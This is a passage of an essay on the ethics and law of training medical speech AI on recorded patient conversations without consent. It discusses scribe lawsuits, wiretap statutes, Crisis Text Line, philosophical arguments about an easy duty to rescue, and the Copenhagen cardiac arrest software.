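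Asking about training in every conversation would take clinicians' time. Abridge (2026) reports that its software supports more than 100 million conversations a year, so ten extra seconds in each would add up to nearly 280,000 hours. A clinic could instead put the question on an annual form, and no developer needs every conversation. The company would also have to store each answer with the recording and train only on the recordings of people who agreed, which should be manageable because its software already puts each note in the right patient's record.

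The consent conversation may take doctors longer than ten seconds. *AI Consent Futures* (Wilcox, 2023) summarises a study in which 16 American physicians discussed an imagined consent process for collecting voice data during consultations. They expected patients to ask where the company would keep the recordings and how to have particular statements left out, which would take time away from the visit. This is a good reason to have someone other than the doctor explain, as the Mayo Clinic does for its research recordings, but a weaker reason for not asking patients at all.

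### The lawsuits over Abridge

In November 2026, a mother sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio over its use of Abridge, an AI recording tool. Suing as Jane Doe, she alleges in a federal complaint that the hospital recorded her children's visits without meaningful informed consent, according to WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026). She says nobody told the family that the tool was recording.

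Van Alstin (2026) reports in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that the mother has two children who received care at the hospital, including mental health care. She alleges that the recordings went to Abridge's servers and that the company used them to improve its products. She also alleges that the hospital did not get proper consent for this from parents and sometimes left out details about the training. If that is true, even a parent who had agreed to the recording would have grounds to object.

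The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. It told Van Alstin that it could not discuss the specifics of the case, but said its systems were secure and HIPAA-compliant. The mother wants the court to stop the hospital from using the tool and to award damages.

The two reports differ on how far the case has gone. Van Alstin writes that it has been "awarded class-action status", while WHIO reports only that the mother filed it as a class action. WHIO's version is much more likely, because the articles appeared two days apart and a federal judge normally certifies a class only after both sides have argued about it. No court has yet tested the allegations.

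Jose Saucedo had sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego a year earlier. He learned that his visit had been recorded when he read the notes from it, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* (Becker's Hospital Review). Sharp began using Abridge in April 2025, and Saucedo alleges that it falsely documented patients' consent, as *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) reports. He wants damages, a correction to his medical records, and proper consent in future. Sharp declined to comment.

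eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reports that Saucedo's case was still open in April 2026, when patients sued two more Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. No court appears to have ruled since then on whether Sharp's patients consented. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists another Californian case, *Stewart v. Kurien*, that also involves notes falsely stating that patients consented. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports another class action, under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

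The allegation about false notes is more serious than a claim that a busy doctor forgot to ask for consent. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for Californian clinicians, advises that spoken consent is enough and that the clinician should document it in the chart. It suggests a single line of text. But if software drafts the note, it could insert that line whether or not anyone asked. The audio would be better evidence, although it won't include the question if the clinician asks before starting the recording, as Californian law requires. Clinicians could solve this by asking the patient to confirm her answer once the recording has started.

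### Where the recordings go

The lawsuits have not yet established whether Abridge trains on the visits it records. In the Sutter case, Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) raises the possibility only briefly, alleging that people or systems outside the hospital may use the recordings for purposes such as troubleshooting, quality assurance and "model improvement". The patients' lawyers allege this "upon information and belief", which means they think it is true but do not claim to know it first-hand.

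Abridge's statements do not make clear whether it trains on patients' conversations without their consent. In 2020, it said that it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of transcribed, de-identified conversations from "fully informed and consenting patients". Sisson found it unclear whether the company now also trains on conversations that hospitals send it, and got no reply when he asked. In June 2026, Abridge announced that it was working with the chipmaker NVIDIA to build a model for clinical conversations, and would train it with de-identified data. The announcement does not give the source of the data or mention whether patients agreed. It quotes an NVIDIA executive as saying that "every deployment makes their clinical intelligence smarter and more capable", which could refer to learning from patients' conversations or from clinicians' corrections.

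Patients may have trouble finding out how their recordings are used. Abridge's *Privacy Policy* does not cover recordings that hospitals upload, because the company's contracts with those hospitals govern them. The policy refers patients to their provider. The privacy policy that Sisson found on Sharp's website was dated 14 April 2003.

Under HIPAA, a contractor may de-identify patient data for its own use only if its contract with the hospital allows it. So a hospital can in effect give its patients' permission for training, and the patients usually cannot read the contract.

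### Recording and wiretap law

The Sutter complaint includes claims under three statutes that treat consent differently. The damages in the table are the amounts that Potter Handy cites.

| Law | What it prohibits | Who must consent | What a patient can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | Recording a confidential conversation | Everyone taking part | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damages if that is more |
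| California Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | Disclosing medical information without authorisation, with some exceptions | The patient | $1,000 for a negligent release, without proof of harm, plus any actual damages |
| Federal Wiretap Act | Intercepting a conversation with a device | Usually one person taking part | Up to $10,000 |

At $5,000 each, 10,000 unlawful recordings would cost a hospital $50 million. Alston & Bird, another law firm, notes that plaintiffs used such damages to obtain settlements in earlier cases over website tracking software. If hospitals settle the scribe cases too, courts may not decide the underlying questions for some time.

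Under the federal act, the doctor's consent is usually enough because the doctor is part of the conversation. The main exception is for recordings made in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Patients have argued that a breach of HIPAA triggers this exception, with mixed results in cases about websites. Bloomberg Law's *ZoomCare Defeats Privacy Class Suit Over Use of Google Analytics* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Washington State dismissed such a claim against a clinic chain. Law360's *Veradigm Can't Shake Suit Over Patient Portal Data Tracking* reports that a federal judge in Illinois let wiretap claims proceed against a health technology company. The exception could matter in Dayton because Ohio's wiretap law also generally requires only one person's consent. Patients in California have an easier route because the state's rule is that everyone in the conversation must agree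 to the recording.

The closest Californian ruling to the scribe cases concerns a hospice company whose AI software allegedly recorded clients' phone calls without consent. A federal judge let the claim proceed in January 2025, according to Law360's *Hospice Provider Can’t Dodge Wiretapping, Privacy Lawsuit* (2025). The ruling does not establish that the company broke the law, because judges at that stage assume the plaintiff's allegations are true.

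Two other cases suggest that the right to train on recordings could affect whether the recording itself was lawful. California restricts eavesdropping by outsiders, but a software company can argue that it is only a tool, like a tape recorder. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a judge refused to dismiss a claim over an AI tool for customer service calls. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) concludes that plaintiffs may only need to show that a company could use the conversations, whether or not it did. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports that another judge let a similar case proceed against ConverseNow, which answers calls for restaurants. If courts apply this reasoning to scribes, a contract that allows training could expose a company to claims even if it never trains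 on the recordings.

### Whether de-identification cures an unlawful recording

Suppose a hospital records Anna Reiter in California without asking, and the company later removes her name and disguises her voice so well that nobody could trace her. She could still claim that the recording was unlawful, because the violation happened when it was made. Californian law treats a conversation as confidential if someone taking part wants it to stay private, so even a patient who never gave her name could have a claim. Alston & Bird warn that complying with HIPAA is not a complete defence, since the claims arise under other laws.

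De-identification can still help the hospital by making later disclosures less harmful, and it may defeat a claim that the company passed on identifiable medical information. But a scribe usually receives the original audio before anyone can remove the names. The hospital would probably have to defend that first transfer by relying on its right to use contractors.

Even when a patient consents to being recorded, the purpose she agreed to can matter. Gerke and Simon discuss *US v Hollern*, in which a chiropractor's patients signed forms that let him record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to talk patients into long courses of treatment, and was convicted under the Federal Wiretap Act. The case suggests that a company should not assume that a signature for one purpose covers another. It does not show that a court would treat training a transcription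 program the same way, because that use is far less objectionable.

### The Washington ruling on access

In August 2026, a trial court in Clark County, Washington, considered whether a patient could obtain audio that her clinic had recorded with DAX, an AI scribe (Henry, *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*). The patient, Gail Renee Raphael, had a telehealth appointment at The Vancouver Clinic, and her doctor withdrew from treating her at the end of it. Raphael asked for the recording.

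Washington law gives patients a right to their recorded health information, except when it is used solely for purposes such as quality assurance or administration. The judge found that DAX helps doctors write up the visit, that this is an administrative purpose, and that the clinic therefore did not have to hand over the recording. The American Medical Association and two Washington associations had supported the clinic. They compared the audio to dictation and handwritten notes, and called such material "merely temporary administrative tools".

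The court's ruling was about access, so it does not permit a clinic or a company to train on recordings. Its reasoning might make training harder to defend. The exception covers information used "solely" for the listed purposes, and the judge took "administrative" to refer to an institution's internal operations. Training a product that a company sells to other hospitals is hard to describe as internal, and a recording kept for years as training data is not temporary.

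The ruling comes from one trial court and does not bind judges elsewhere. If others follow it, patients like Saucedo could find it harder to get the audio that might show whether anyone asked for their consent. They could still request it in a lawsuit, but the associations argued that such material should be protected from those requests too.

### Crisis Text Line and terms of service

Some organisations rely on terms of service instead of asking people directly. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, lets people in distress text with trained volunteers. Their messages raise the same problem as recorded calls to a crisis line, and people often send them when they are in no state to read a legal document.

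The charity analysed the messages to help its volunteers. Its co-founder Nancy Lublin said in a 2015 talk that the words "mg" and "rubber band" together almost always pointed to substance abuse, so the software could suggest nearby drug clinics to the volunteer. This resembles the second permission, processing for care. The charity later shared anonymised messages with academic researchers, and an ethics committee assessed their proposals. It also licensed data to Loris.ai, a for-profit subsidiary that trained AI to handle customer service conversations.

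*Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) recounts what followed. Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, objected publicly in November 2021 to treating a link to the terms of service as consent. Politico reported on Loris.ai on 28 January 2022, and a member of the Federal Communications Commission demanded that the sharing stop. Within three days of the Politico article, Crisis Text Line had ended the arrangement and asked Loris.ai to delete the data.

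The terms may well have allowed the sharing as a matter of contract. But Danah Boyd, a former chair of the charity's board, admitted that "no one would read it" and that people in crisis were not consenting to be studied. If the charity expected nobody to read its terms, it could not reasonably treat people's acceptance as an informed decision.

Eysenbach is more sympathetic to the academic sharing, since researchers may often use de-identified data without explicit consent and the charity required ethics approval. Eysenbach edits the journal that published the charity's account of that programme, so this is partly a defence of the journal's own decision. The distinction between academic and commercial sharing is still useful, because members of the ethics committee were apparently not consulted about Loris.ai, and the charity had earlier said that it would never share the data with commercial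 organisations.

People were angry that a company had used conversations about suicide and self-harm to improve customer service, not about a leak. Eysenbach does not report that anyone re-identified a texter. De-identification does not answer an objection to how the conversations were used. Public pressure ended the arrangement, not a court ruling, so the case is better evidence of what people will accept than of what the law requires.

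### Whether refusing is free

A patient who is allowed to refuse a scribe may still feel pressure to accept one. Gerke and Simon comment on an invented case in which a patient, XY, wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms without being recorded. XY refuses the scribe on a form that promises this will not affect their care. At the visit, a medical assistant explains that most patients consent, and the doctor says, "I rely on this technology". XY gives in and never asks about the drugs.

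Nobody threatens XY, but the clinic has no plan for a patient who refuses, so XY has to inconvenience the doctor to use a right promised in the form. Gerke and Simon point out that patients who tend to defer to doctors may find this especially hard, and that others have no practical way to see a different doctor. They recommend that clinics set up an alternative way of working for patients who refuse and explain the tool in a short video.

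The physicians in Wilcox's study had similar worries. They thought patients who knew about the data collection might hold back important information, and that doctors might become more guarded too. They worried that software would record a joke as a serious statement and someone would lose their eligibility for a service as a result. They also worried that insurers might get hold of the data, and that a record of violence by a partner could put a patient in danger. They saw advantages too, such as preserving patients' own words and helping them remember advice, though nearly all who mentioned benefits attached conditions.

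The study had sixteen physicians discuss an imagined system, so it does not measure how often patients would withhold information. It also covered recordings used both to run an assistant and to train models, so it is unclear how much of the concern was about training. Some of the harm would occur without training, because a patient who is afraid of being recorded may keep quiet even if the company deletes the audio the same day.

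Refusing training should be much easier than refusing the scribe. If Anna Reiter refuses the scribe, Dr Brandt has to type, but if she refuses only the training, Dr Brandt can work as before and need not know her answer. A clinic that combines the two in one question removes this advantage, because a patient can then refuse training only by making more work for her doctor. The hospital could still have a reason to push for agreement if, for example, the company offered it a discount in return for data.

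Patients should also be able to change their minds. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Sisson that consent should be separate from other paperwork, that patients should be able to withdraw it, and that "Once every 10 years is not enough". A clinician can stop a recording immediately, but withdrawing it from training is simple only before training starts. A company could wait a month or two before training on new recordings to give patients time to reconsider.

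### Clinicians are recorded too

Dr Brandt starts the recording and so presumably consents to being recorded, but that does not mean Dr Brandt has agreed to let the company train on the recording. The clinic may also have made using the scribe part of the job, and someone who depends on the clinic for a salary may find it as hard to refuse as a patient does.

Clinicians also provide far more speech than any patient. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 200 days a year, and talks for five minutes in each visit, gives the company more than 300 hours of audio. That much speech makes a doctor's voice easier to recognise, and HIPAA's rules on de-identification do not protect the staff. The physicians in Wilcox's study also worried about legal risks, including whether lawyers could obtain the recordings for use in court.

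Consent is more complicated when the person speaking did not start the recording. Abridge is extending its scribe to conversations between nurses and patients, and plans to connect it to hospital "smart rooms". A nurse who walks into such a room may not know whether a colleague has left the scribe running.

A hospital should therefore tell its staff whether the company trains on their speech, and let them refuse this while still using the scribe. It should also decide in advance whether managers may use the recordings to judge staff's work. Developers might not lose much data by letting staff refuse, since almost every clinician in the Mayo Clinic's study agreed to be recorded.

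## Whether public benefit can justify use without consent

The second premise of the argument is that society gains enough from medical speech systems to make up for not asking each patient for consent. Le-Duc and colleagues don't defend it, but several philosophers and lawyers have defended similar claims about health records. Most of their arguments apply to recordings too, although voices are harder to de-identify than text.

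### The duty of easy rescue

The fullest defence comes from Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*. They start from the philosopher Peter Singer's example of someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond. The passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial next to a child's life. They also describe a collective version of this duty, in which everyone ought to give a few millilitres of blood if they could do so easily and it would end the blood shortage.

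Applied to health records, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People ought to help others when it costs them little and the benefit is large.
2. Research on health records can save lives and relieve suffering.
3. Contributing a record costs a patient almost nothing. She doesn't have to do anything, and the extra risk of a privacy breach is minimal.
4. Asking for consent damages the research, because people who agree differ from people who don't.
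5. Ethics committees should therefore let researchers use records without consent, by default, when the risk is minimal and the research has significant value.

For the third step, Porsdam Mann and colleagues use the US government's list of large data breaches to estimate that breaches at healthcare providers expose about 0.02% of Americans' records each year. They compare this with the roughly 0.7% of Americans injured on the roads each year. They also point out that a hospital can lose a record whether or not the patient agreed to research.

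Their 0.02% estimate omits most of the breaches on the list. Healthcare providers accounted for about 69,000 of the more than one million records breached each year. Most of the rest came from contractors that managed data for providers. The estimate excludes these contractors because they don't carry out health research. That reason is weaker for ambient scribes, since the contractor that processes a recording may also want to train on it. Including all the breaches raises the figure to about 0.33%, or one person in 300. This is still lower than the risk of a road injury, but it is about 15 times the original estimate.

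The argument also has limits that matter for speech, and it would not justify a hospital giving a company its unedited archive. If the risk is more than minimal, Porsdam Mann and colleagues want researchers to ask for consent wherever practicable. They expect higher risks in studies of mental health or rare diseases, and in studies that need fully identifiable data. They would reject research that is unlikely to have significant value, and they want researchers to use existing data where possible. They also want public funds to compensate people harmed by a breach.

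### Ploug's reply

The philosopher Thomas Ploug denies that patients have a strict duty to contribute their health records to research (*In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, 2020). He also disputes that contributing is nearly harmless and that consent bias is a strong reason to stop asking for consent.

Ploug objects that Porsdam Mann and colleagues have described a duty to do favours, which is much less plausible than a duty to rescue. Buying an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing would cost little and give great pleasure, but nobody has to do it. This is a fair criticism of their definition, but it weakens their argument less, because most medical research aims to prevent harm, such as the harm a patient could suffer if she can't explain her chest pain to a doctor.

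His objection about uncertainty is stronger. Wading into the pond will probably save the child, but a health record goes into a study that may find nothing, or find something no clinic ever uses. Someone who wanted to prevent as much harm as possible might do better to donate blood or give money to famine relief. Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer that people who sign an organ donor card can't be sure of helping anyone either. They could add that a patient who gives blood can also let researchers use her records, since this takes none of her time.

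Some accounts of the duty to rescue are much narrower than Singer's. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan, whom Ploug discusses, limits the strict duty to accident victims we come across when nobody else can help. She also describes a looser duty to help people in need, but lets us choose whom to help and how. *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* (2022) sets out similar conditions, including that nobody else is better able to help. Training a speech recogniser rarely meets that condition, because thousands of other patients could supply a recording. For the same reason, a developer can usually accept a refusal.

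Even if Anna Reiter ought to contribute her recording, it doesn't follow that a company may take it. Someone who ought to give to charity can still complain if the charity takes her savings without her permission. Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply that societies already impose burdens such as taxes, jury duty and childhood vaccination for the common good.

Ploug thinks taxes are a poor comparison. Tax money reveals nothing about the taxpayer, who can't predict what it will pay for. A health record is about the patient and contributes directly to a particular result, so Ploug argues that the patient bears more responsibility for that result and should be able to choose whether to contribute to it. This argument is stronger for a diagnostic model trained on 200 people with a rare disease than for a speech recogniser trained on millions of conversations, where one patient hardly affects the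 outcome.

States sometimes require personal information. Porsdam Mann and colleagues mention that British doctors must report the names of people suspected of having certain infectious diseases. But Parliament made that rule in public and can repeal it, while a contract between a clinic and a software company has no comparable authority.

Ploug cites studies in which 12 to 15% of patients had withheld information from clinicians because of privacy worries, which can make their care worse. He also describes harms that occur even when nobody identifies a patient. One study calculated that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost society about €1,400 more a year in healthcare than the average person. Ploug thinks such findings can add to the stigma of obesity. A speech model that linked a regional accent with missed appointments might similarly stigmatize people with that accent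 who were never recorded.

These group harms are real, but individual consent doesn't prevent them very well. If Anna Reiter refuses and her neighbours agree, the researchers can still publish a finding that embarrasses the whole village. Ploug answers that people who are asked can press researchers to change a project and can encourage others to refuse. That could work for a well-known national project, but patients are less likely to organise when a clinic asks them one at a time, so someone should also review the project's purpose.

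Ploug argues that consent bias can't create a duty to take part. At most, it gives a reason to make participation compulsory if people already have such a duty. He also wants evidence that bias is likely in the particular project and would cause significant harm. This seems reasonable, since the size and direction of the bias vary so much between studies. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would reply that nobody can measure the bias exactly without data on the people who refused, though a pilot study could give a rough estimate.

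### Fairness and solidarity

Another argument appeals to fairness. Patients benefit from treatments that researchers developed with the help of earlier patients, so it seems unfair to accept the treatments but refuse to contribute to research. The philosopher John Harris made a well-known version of this argument in 2005, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite his paper when they compare research with taxes and jury duty.

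One objection is that patients already contribute through taxes, insurance or fees. A defender can correctly answer that a recogniser must be trained on recordings of slurred speech to recognise it, but a developer can pay willing people with slurred speech to be recorded. Fairness also obliges people to contribute only in proportion to what they receive, so it gives patients little reason to contribute if the finished system won't recognise their dialect.

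Other people appeal to solidarity, the willingness to accept some burden to help others in the same position. In a public health service, each patient's data might help the next patient, much as healthy people's taxes pay for the sick. But a patient who doesn't know about the recording hasn't shown that willingness. Defenders can reply that institutions often organise solidarity without asking each person, as with compulsory health insurance.

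Ploug adds that research can weaken solidarity. In 1993, two surgeons argued that hospitals should not offer coronary bypass operations to smokers, because smokers could remove the cause of their illness themselves. Patients might contribute data out of solidarity, and others might then use the results to argue for treating them last. The appeal to solidarity is most convincing when the service that collects the recordings uses what it learns to treat everyone.

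### Evans and the missing voices

In *The HIPAA Privacy Rule at Age 25* (2023), the law professor Barbara Evans argues that strong consent rules can make healthcare less equal, because developers need diverse data to correct the racial, gender and economic biases in medical AI. She writes that current tools tend to work better for white men treated at leading academic hospitals than for everyone else.

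This could happen with speech. If fewer speakers of a minority dialect agree to recording, the recogniser is trained on less of that dialect and makes more mistakes with it. Those mistakes affect all the dialect's speakers, including those who agreed.

Evans also doubts that consent protects privacy. She prefers an older approach, familiar from medical confidentiality, in which the people who hold data have legal duties to handle it with care. A patient gains little from the right to consent if the company holding the data is careless. But Evans doesn't think American law currently imposes strong enough duties. She doesn't consider access without consent wrong in itself, but she thinks the weak protections that accompany it make it a problem. Someone who cites her in favour of training today therefore has to show that the protections have improved.

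The best objection to her argument about diversity is that using everyone's data doesn't produce a system that works for everyone. Developers in Copenhagen trained a system on recorded emergency calls without selecting for people who had agreed, and it still missed more cardiac arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a strong dialect. In a later Danish project on strokes, *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023) also expected their software to make more transcription errors with non-native speakers. They describe their sample as "representative—and therefore unbalanced".

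If 2% of callers have a particular accent, only about 2% of a representative sample of calls will include it. A developer who wants the system to understand those callers needs to find more recordings of them. Evans could reply that this is easier in a large archive than in a waiting room, and she may be right about very rare kinds of speech. For less rare kinds, the developer can recruit volunteers. People with rare voices also face a greater risk of being identified when someone uses their recordings without consent, because fewer other people could be the speaker.

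### Being wronged without being harmed

So far, both sides have mostly argued about harm. But suppose a company uses Anna Reiter's recording, thoroughly disguised, to build a program that helps insurers catch people who exaggerate their disabilities. Nobody identifies her, she never makes an insurance claim, and she never hears of the program, so she is no worse off.

She still seems to have a complaint. She told Dr Brandt about the tremor and the tray because she wanted treatment, and she would have refused to help an insurer. The clinic took what she said in confidence and used it for a purpose she rejects. To harm someone is to leave her worse off, while to wrong her is to fail to respect a claim she has on how others treat her. If a patient refuses to let students watch her operation, the surgeon wrongs her by letting them watch anyway, even if she is asleep and never finds out.

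De-identification protects people much better against harm than against this kind of wrong. People were angry at Crisis Text Line over a wrong of this kind.

Patients have a stronger complaint about a use they dislike when it depends on what they said in private and has little to do with their care. Training the clinic's transcription software on a patient's recording would be a milder case than the insurer's program, and some patients wouldn't mind it at all. An opponent could say that if it wrongs people to use their information for any end they dislike, wrongs become far too common, because a hospital would wrong a patient by including her in statistics for a government she voted against. But a count of visits reveals nothing she confided, and hospitals have to count their patients to run.

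A large benefit can also outweigh a small wrong. Doctors may break confidentiality to prevent serious danger, so a patient's objection isn't always decisive. But Porsdam Mann and colleagues treat the risk of a data breach as the most important drawback of sharing data. If using the data without consent also wrongs people, the benefit has to outweigh that wrong too, even if the data is kept secure.

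Ploug argues that an ethics committee can't do this weighing for patients because it doesn't know each patient's values. The committee can probably predict that few patients would object to better translation and many to the insurer's program, but it can't know that Anna Reiter's brother lost his disability payments last year.

### The Copenhagen emergency calls

When someone's heart stops, every minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%, according to Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*. Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen were missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests during the call, so they could not tell those callers to start chest compressions. Using recorded speech to train software that catches these cases should count as a rescue if any use of recorded speech does.

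*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of software built by the Danish company Corti. The software transcribed each call and estimated from the transcript whether someone's heart had stopped. Its developers trained it on the emergency service's calls from 2014. In 108,607 calls, including 918 cardiac arrests, it recognised 84.1% of the arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers. Its median time to recognise an arrest was 44 seconds, ten seconds faster than theirs. It also raised more false alarms, and only about one in five of its alerts was correct.

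Zicari and colleagues report that callers had not consented, because they did not know that AI was involved or that the service used their calls for analysis and research. The 2019 study lists approvals from the Danish Health Authority, the Danish Data Protection Agency and a regional ethics committee, but does not mention consent from callers or patients.

Neither these approvals nor the papers show which GDPR exemption allowed the service to use health data without explicit consent. Zicari and colleagues give the example of an exemption that protects the vital interests of a person who can't consent. They did not assess whether the service complied with the law, though the service told them it had. Two of the service's researchers co-wrote the assessment, so it was not fully independent.

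The vital-interests exemption might cover software that analyses a call while the patient is unconscious. It is a poor basis for training that software, because analysing a call made in 2014 several years later could no longer help that patient. A research exemption seems a more likely basis.

The service could hardly have asked callers for consent during the calls. Contacting more than 100,000 callers afterwards would also have been a large task, though announcing the project publicly would not have been.

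### What the randomised trial found

The service then tested whether the software helped dispatchers on live calls. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The software listened to calls, and when it flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer decided at random whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls but analysed only 654, because most of the others were false alarms.

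| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by dispatchers | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatchers gave resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = .15), and dispatchers with alerts were no faster. But across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software by itself recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers.

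The trial does not rule out a benefit from the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, and a rough calculation from their figures puts the effect between a loss of two points and a gain of seven. There was also little room for improvement, since dispatchers without alerts missed only 32 cases. The trial did not measure survival. The researchers told Zicari and colleagues that doing so would have taken several centres or about eight years.

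If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, and some other patients might have waited longer. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) suggests that dispatchers may have ignored alerts because they lacked training, did not trust software that gave no reasons, or saw too many false alarms. No study has tested these explanations.

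The dispatchers did give written consent, because the trial treated them as participants. There were only about 65 of them, so they were also the easiest people to ask. The regional ethics committee waived its review of the trial. Zicari and colleagues questioned whether patients and callers should have counted as participants too. They raised the possibility of consulting the community, or of deferred consent, which researchers seek after the emergency.

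The emergency service began using the software in autumn 2020, before the trial's results appeared. After they appeared, Scholz, Collatz-Christensen and colleagues (2022) still wrote in *Artificial intelligence in Emergency Medical Services dispatching* that such software "can increase" recognition of cardiac arrest by 16%. That figure matches the gap in the 2019 study, where the software's recognition rate (84.1%) was 16% higher than the dispatchers' (72.5%). No one measured such an improvement in dispatchers who used the software. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, also cites the 2019 figures as evidence of "clear potential".

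The service wasn't wrong to try, because the researchers couldn't know the result in advance and an attempt to catch missed cardiac arrests easily meets the test of likely value that Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose. But the case supports Ploug's warning that good research may not lead to better care. A hospital that wants to keep using such a system, or to reuse the recordings, should rely on measured benefits to patients.

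The service has already reused some of its calls. Wenstrup and colleagues used a speech recogniser, trained on 3,811 of them for the earlier project, to look for strokes in calls to a medical helpline. Their system recognised 63.0% of strokes, compared with 52.7% for the call-takers, and raised fewer false alarms. The result is encouraging, but it comes from recorded calls, as did the 2019 cardiac arrest figures.

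### When commercial training serves the public

According to Zicari and colleagues, the Copenhagen training data belong to the emergency service and the model belongs to Corti. The outside experts could not examine in detail how the model worked. But ready-made software had performed poorly with the bad sound and distressed voices on emergency calls, and no Danish language model was readily available in 2018. Corti's profit is not an objection in itself, since it does not make the model less useful.

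Suppose two developers, a charity and a company, each ask a hospital for 10,000 recorded consultations to build a translation tool for patients. The charity plans to offer its tool free to every clinic, while the company plans to sell subscriptions to hospitals and keep its model secret.

The charity's tool will probably reach more patients, including those in clinics with no money for interpreters. But a free tool can still harm patients if it mistranslates a dose, and a charity with little income may struggle to correct its mistakes. The company might hire medical interpreters to check the output and fix errors quickly. If the company's tool is much safer and public hospitals can afford it, it could do more good than the free one.

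The company can't count its own revenue as a public benefit. The duty of easy rescue concerns people who need help, and that doesn't include shareholders who want a return. Saving money on consent doesn't count either, unless the saving reaches patients. If the company could pay volunteers but uses the archive because it is cheaper, it keeps the savings while patients lose their say. And if a competitor already sells an equally good tool trained on recordings from people who agreed, a second tool adds little benefit that could justify skipping consent.

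The benefit to weigh is therefore how much more these recordings help than the best alternative would. Developers can sometimes measure this. Wenstrup and colleagues replaced their speech recogniser, which was trained on emergency calls, with OpenAI's general-purpose Whisper, and their system performed only slightly worse. They also retrained the part that detects strokes without about 156,000 emergency calls. Its sensitivity fell from 63.0% to 60.4%, which would mean about 20 more missed strokes out of 757 in their test year. That loss matters, but the benefit from using the emergency calls is much smaller than the whole system's advantage over call-takers.

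Public benefit also depends on price. Ploug gives the example of a company with a monopoly on HIV drugs in South Africa, which could make the most profit at a price that only the richest tenth could afford. Similarly, if a translation company sold its tool only to expensive private hospitals, many of the patients whose speech trained it could never use it.

Commercial sales can also spread a benefit. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022), co-written by two Corti employees, describes a plan to study cardiac arrest software in the Welsh Ambulance Service. If what Corti learned from Danish calls helps someone in Cardiff, the public benefits as well as the company. A Danish caller might be glad of that and still object if Corti used the same recordings to train software for selling insurance by telephone.

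The charity could give its translator away for free and leave the recordings of the consultations at the hospital. If it published the recordings too, anyone could train on them, including the insurer that Anna Reiter would have refused.

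## Epidemiology and disease registries as precedents

Epidemiologists study who gets a disease, where and when, and they have long used information about people who never agreed to take part. When cholera broke out in Soho in 1854, the London doctor John Snow got a list of the dead from the General Register Office and visited their addresses to find out where each household got its water. The argument's fourth premise is right that population research has long done without individual consent. But Le-Duc and colleagues attribute this to de-identification, whereas Snow had names and addresses, as do the disease registries that supply much of modern epidemiology's data.

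### Why a cancer registry needs names

A cancer registry tries to record every case of cancer in a population. Suppose Karl Reiter develops bowel cancer in a country with a registry. The laboratory that examines his biopsy and the hospital that operates on him each send the registry a report. If he dies, his death certificate may also list the cancer. The registry has to recognise that all three documents concern one man with one tumour, and without his name, date of birth or patient number it could count him three times.

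The registry also needs patients' identifying details later. It checks its list against the register of deaths to calculate how long patients survive. To find out whether a chemical causes cancer, researchers compare the registry with a list of people who worked at a factory that used it. A code that only the hospital can link to a patient wouldn't work for this comparison, because the factory's list doesn't include it.

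The registry's most basic figure is the incidence rate, the number of new cases in a year divided by the number of people in the area. The population figure comes from the census, so every missing case makes the rate too low. A town of 200,000 people with 100 new cases a year has a rate of 50 per 100,000. If its hospital starts asking for consent and a third of patients never reply, the registry will count 67 cases and the recorded rate will fall to about 33. The fall would look like successful prevention, and a neighbouring town whose hospital followed up unanswered letters would seem to have a cancer cluster.

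### The threat to English registries

English doctors had sent patients' details to cancer registries for decades, usually without telling the patients. The legal authority for this was weak, because doctors owe patients a duty of confidentiality under the common law (judge-made law), and Parliament had never lifted that duty for cancer registration.

In 2000, a stricter data protection law came into force, and the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, told them not to pass personal details to registries automatically before informing the patient, except in very unusual circumstances. Registries warned that their data would soon be too incomplete to use.

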